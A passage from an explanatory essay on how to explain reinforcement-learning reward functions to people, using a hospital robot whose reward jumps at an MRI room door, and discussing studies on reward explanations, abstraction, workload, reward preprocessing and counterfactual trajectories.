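When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop feature was 0.137, compared with 0.062 when the robot gave no context. For distance from a person, it rose from 0.022 to 0.099. In effect, people who showed a safe distance were demonstrating a threshold, while those who moved the mug as far as possible were demonstrating a gradual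 preference. The true reward in the study increased steadily with distance, so the threshold demonstrations could make distance seem less important than it was.

The researchers suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour. The robot could also ask about the shape directly, for example whether the mug's distance from the laptop still matters beyond 30 cm.

The same issue arises with language models. Developers often train them with a reward that scores a whole answer, and two nearly identical answers can have very different rewards. Adding the word "not" to a sentence about a drug, for example, can make a good answer dangerous. A scoring rubric resembles the hospital robot's reward if it gives points by degree for clarity and no points at all for a dangerous dose. A person reading the rubric needs to know which criteria are scored by degree and which are all-or-nothing.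 Sanneman and colleagues suggest simplified explanations of language-model rewards as future work, but their experimental evidence covers only grids and colours.

### Which explanations people understood

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of techniques for explaining rewards. They gave people different explanations of rewards with different numbers of features, and measured understanding and workload.

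When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported more workload. Giving them direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information was also associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

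These results support giving the hospital staff the full reward if it has only three features, and a summary if it has twenty. They don't show which form suits a reward with jumps, because the study measured complexity by the number of features. By that measure, the eight-bin colour reward, which depends only on blue, is simpler than a reward that rises steadily with each of two features.

The later experiments in Sanneman's thesis also varied how many tasks a person did at once and how many agents were involved. Sanneman reports a similar trade-off between complete information and workload across the experiments, and stresses that an abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user. A nurse pushing a bed past the robot might need to be told only "it will keep clear of you, and it won't go into the MRI room".

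More information doesn't always increase workload, however. Sanneman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations reduced workload by making critical information easier to get, and others in which they increased it or made little difference.

Combining two kinds of explanation can help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars that divided the agent's expected future reward by type, maps of what the agent focused on, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

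Bars of this kind could show jumps clearly. For each move the hospital robot might make, one bar would show the expected loss from being close to people, and another the expected loss from entering the MRI room. At the door, the second bar would be tiny for every move except going in. The nurse would see the size of the jump only if she looked at the bars when the robot was near the door.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people working with AI agents, compared a wider set of explanations, including decision trees and plain language. It found benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened if something had been different, and shortcomings in confidence scores. The study explained agents in general, not rewards, but a counterfactual such as "if the robot had gone one metre further, it would have lost 50" is a natural way to explain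 a jump in a reward.

### Showing a simpler reward with the same behaviour

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose replacing the agent's reward with a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it. A program looks for an easily read reward among those that lead to the same best behaviour. The designer decides what makes a reward easy to read, such as having few nonzero values or changing gradually. Jenner and Gleave report that the processed rewards are often much easier for people to understand than the originals.

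The corridor from the previous section shows how much choice this leaves. Its goal-only reward is already sparse. A search for a smooth version could use potential-based shaping to give every forward step the same reward of 0.21. Each step back would then have a reward between -0.34 and -0.24. A person would see a jump in the goal-only reward and steady progress in the smooth one.

A designer can sometimes turn a discontinuous reward into a continuous one just for the explanation. This makes it easier to see which way the agent will go from any cell, although the original sparse reward shows more clearly what the agent is trying to reach.

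A search for the sparsest reward can also give odd results. If the MRI room has 20 cells and one door, and the robot can wait or move to a neighbouring cell, then 83 possible moves end inside the room, and each loses 50. Giving every cell in the room a potential of −5,000 and every other cell 0 produces an equivalent reward in which the room affects only two moves. Entering loses 5,000, leaving gains 5,000, and moves within the room lose nothing.

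This version is correct if the rewards are discounted. Going in and coming straight out earns −5,000 + 0.99 × 5,000 = −50, as before. But most people would just add −5,000 and 5,000 and conclude that a trip through the room carries no penalty. They might also think the robot will try to reach the door from the inside to collect a bonus. The original does better on a measure that adds up the sizes of the rewards instead of counting them, because it totals 4,150 over the 83 moves and the new version totals 10,000.

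So a processed reward can lead to the best behaviour but still misrepresent how good or bad each situation is. Someone who asks how much the robot loses per step in the MRI room should be told 50, not zero. The two rewards may also stop being equivalent if the discount rate changes. At 0.999, the brief visit would lose 5 under the displayed reward but still lose 50 under the original.

An engineer correcting a reward needs to see the one the agent was trained on. If she took the displayed version, deleted its strange bonus for leaving, and retrained the robot on the result, a robot that ended up inside would lose only 0.1 per step by staying there. Shaping also affects how quickly an agent learns, so the displayed reward might not help her find out why training was slow.

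Another option is to train the agent on a readable reward from the start, so that people see the reward the agent uses. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) presents a method in which an expert who already knows the best behaviour designs a reward that keeps that behaviour optimal, helps the agent learn quickly and has few non-zero values.

In one of the test tasks, the agent moves along a line, picks up a key and takes it to a goal. A later version of the method restricts the reward to a small tree of features, such as whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the goal. But that version changes the reward during training to suit what the agent has learned so far, so an explanation given early in training could be out of date by the end. The experiments measure how fast agents learn from the new rewards, not how well people understand those rewards.

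### The case against approximate explanations

Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think people should avoid approximate explanations added to a system after it is built. The main worry is that these explanations can look as trustworthy where they are wrong as where they are right.

Suppose the hospital divides its floor into blocks of 5 m by 5 m and labels each with its average reward. If half of the MRI room is in one block and half in the next, each block contains 10 square metres of the room and 15 of ordinary floor, and both average about −20. The robot uses the corridor in those blocks all the time, but a nurse who saw the labels could reasonably conclude that it avoids the corridor, and leave a bed in its way.

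They reply that many systems have no explanation at all, so an approximate one still has practical value. They believe simplified explanations are important to study even if these are less faithful than the alternatives, and they say their own backgrounds incline them towards this view.

The reply is reasonable when the alternative is no explanation, but less convincing when the designer knows the reward exactly. In that case, the hospital could add a range to each label, as on the earlier hazard map. The corridor's label would become "average −20, but anywhere from 0 to −50", and the nurse would know not to rely on the average.

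The danger of an approximation depends partly on the shape of the reward. Away from the MRI room, a single value can approximate the true reward to within 0.17 throughout any region where the distance to the nearest person varies by no more than 1 m. This guarantee does not extend to regions that include part of the room. The objection is therefore strongest for regions that contain jumps and weaker for small regions where the reward changes gradually.

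Sanneman and colleagues also worry that an engineer deciding how much detail to give might choose a thorough explanation that exhausts the people who have to use it. They suggest first setting an acceptable workload, then finding the corresponding complexity and choosing the least distorted summary of that complexity. On the fitted line for their grid survey, a workload limit of 130 allows 1.5 bits, which is the complexity of the best three regions on the Manhattan grid. Complexity predicted workload only weakly on that grid, so the hospital would still have to ask its nurses.

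### Preparing an explanation

The first step is to look for jumps, which an engineer can tell from steep slopes by comparing the rewards of nearby states at two spacings. If the robot moves 1 m towards a person, its reward changes by 0.33, and if it moves 10 cm, by 0.033. Across the door of the MRI room, the change is 50 at either distance. With a learned reward that has many features, she could change one feature at a time and look for differences in reward that don't shrink as the steps get smaller. She should include situations that the robot avoids, because its logs won't contain them.

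She can then put a border at each jump. She makes the MRI room its own region and leaves it out when dividing up the rest of the reward, so that its variance doesn't outweigh everything else. If the rest changes gradually and is easy to put into words, a sentence may describe it better than more regions would.

If she does use regions, each label should include the largest error as well as the value. The label for the band between 1 m and 2 m from a person would be "−0.5, within 0.17", and the label for the MRI room would be "−50, exact". A region with a large error probably contains a jump that she missed.

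Pairs of examples can help people see where the borders are. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert) presents a method that shows people two paths from the same starting point, along with the average reward of each. A car that stays in its lane might score 4 and one that swerves might score 2, which suggests that the reward penalises swerving. The method looks for short, similar paths with different rewards, so it should tend to find jumps in the reward.

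However, averaging makes a jump look smaller on a longer path. One step in the MRI room lowers the average reward by 5 on a path of ten steps, but only by 2 on a path of 25. Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a neural network in place of a person. The examples helped the network predict the rewards of paths it had not seen, but a nurse might learn different things from them.

The last step is to test the listener near the borders, where she is most likely to be wrong. The tester could ask a nurse who has learned the three bands how much worse it is for the robot to be 1.9 m from her than 2.1 m. The correct answer is "hardly at all", since the reward differs by only 0.07. If she answers "a lot", she has mistaken the edge of a band for a jump in the reward. The tester should also ask how much worse it is for the robot to be just inside the door of the MRI room than just outside. An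 answer of "only a little" shows that she has missed the real jump.

She could also predict that the robot will wait if the only route that avoids the MRI room is blocked and nobody is nearby. Even waiting forever would lose only 10, while a single step inside would lose 50.
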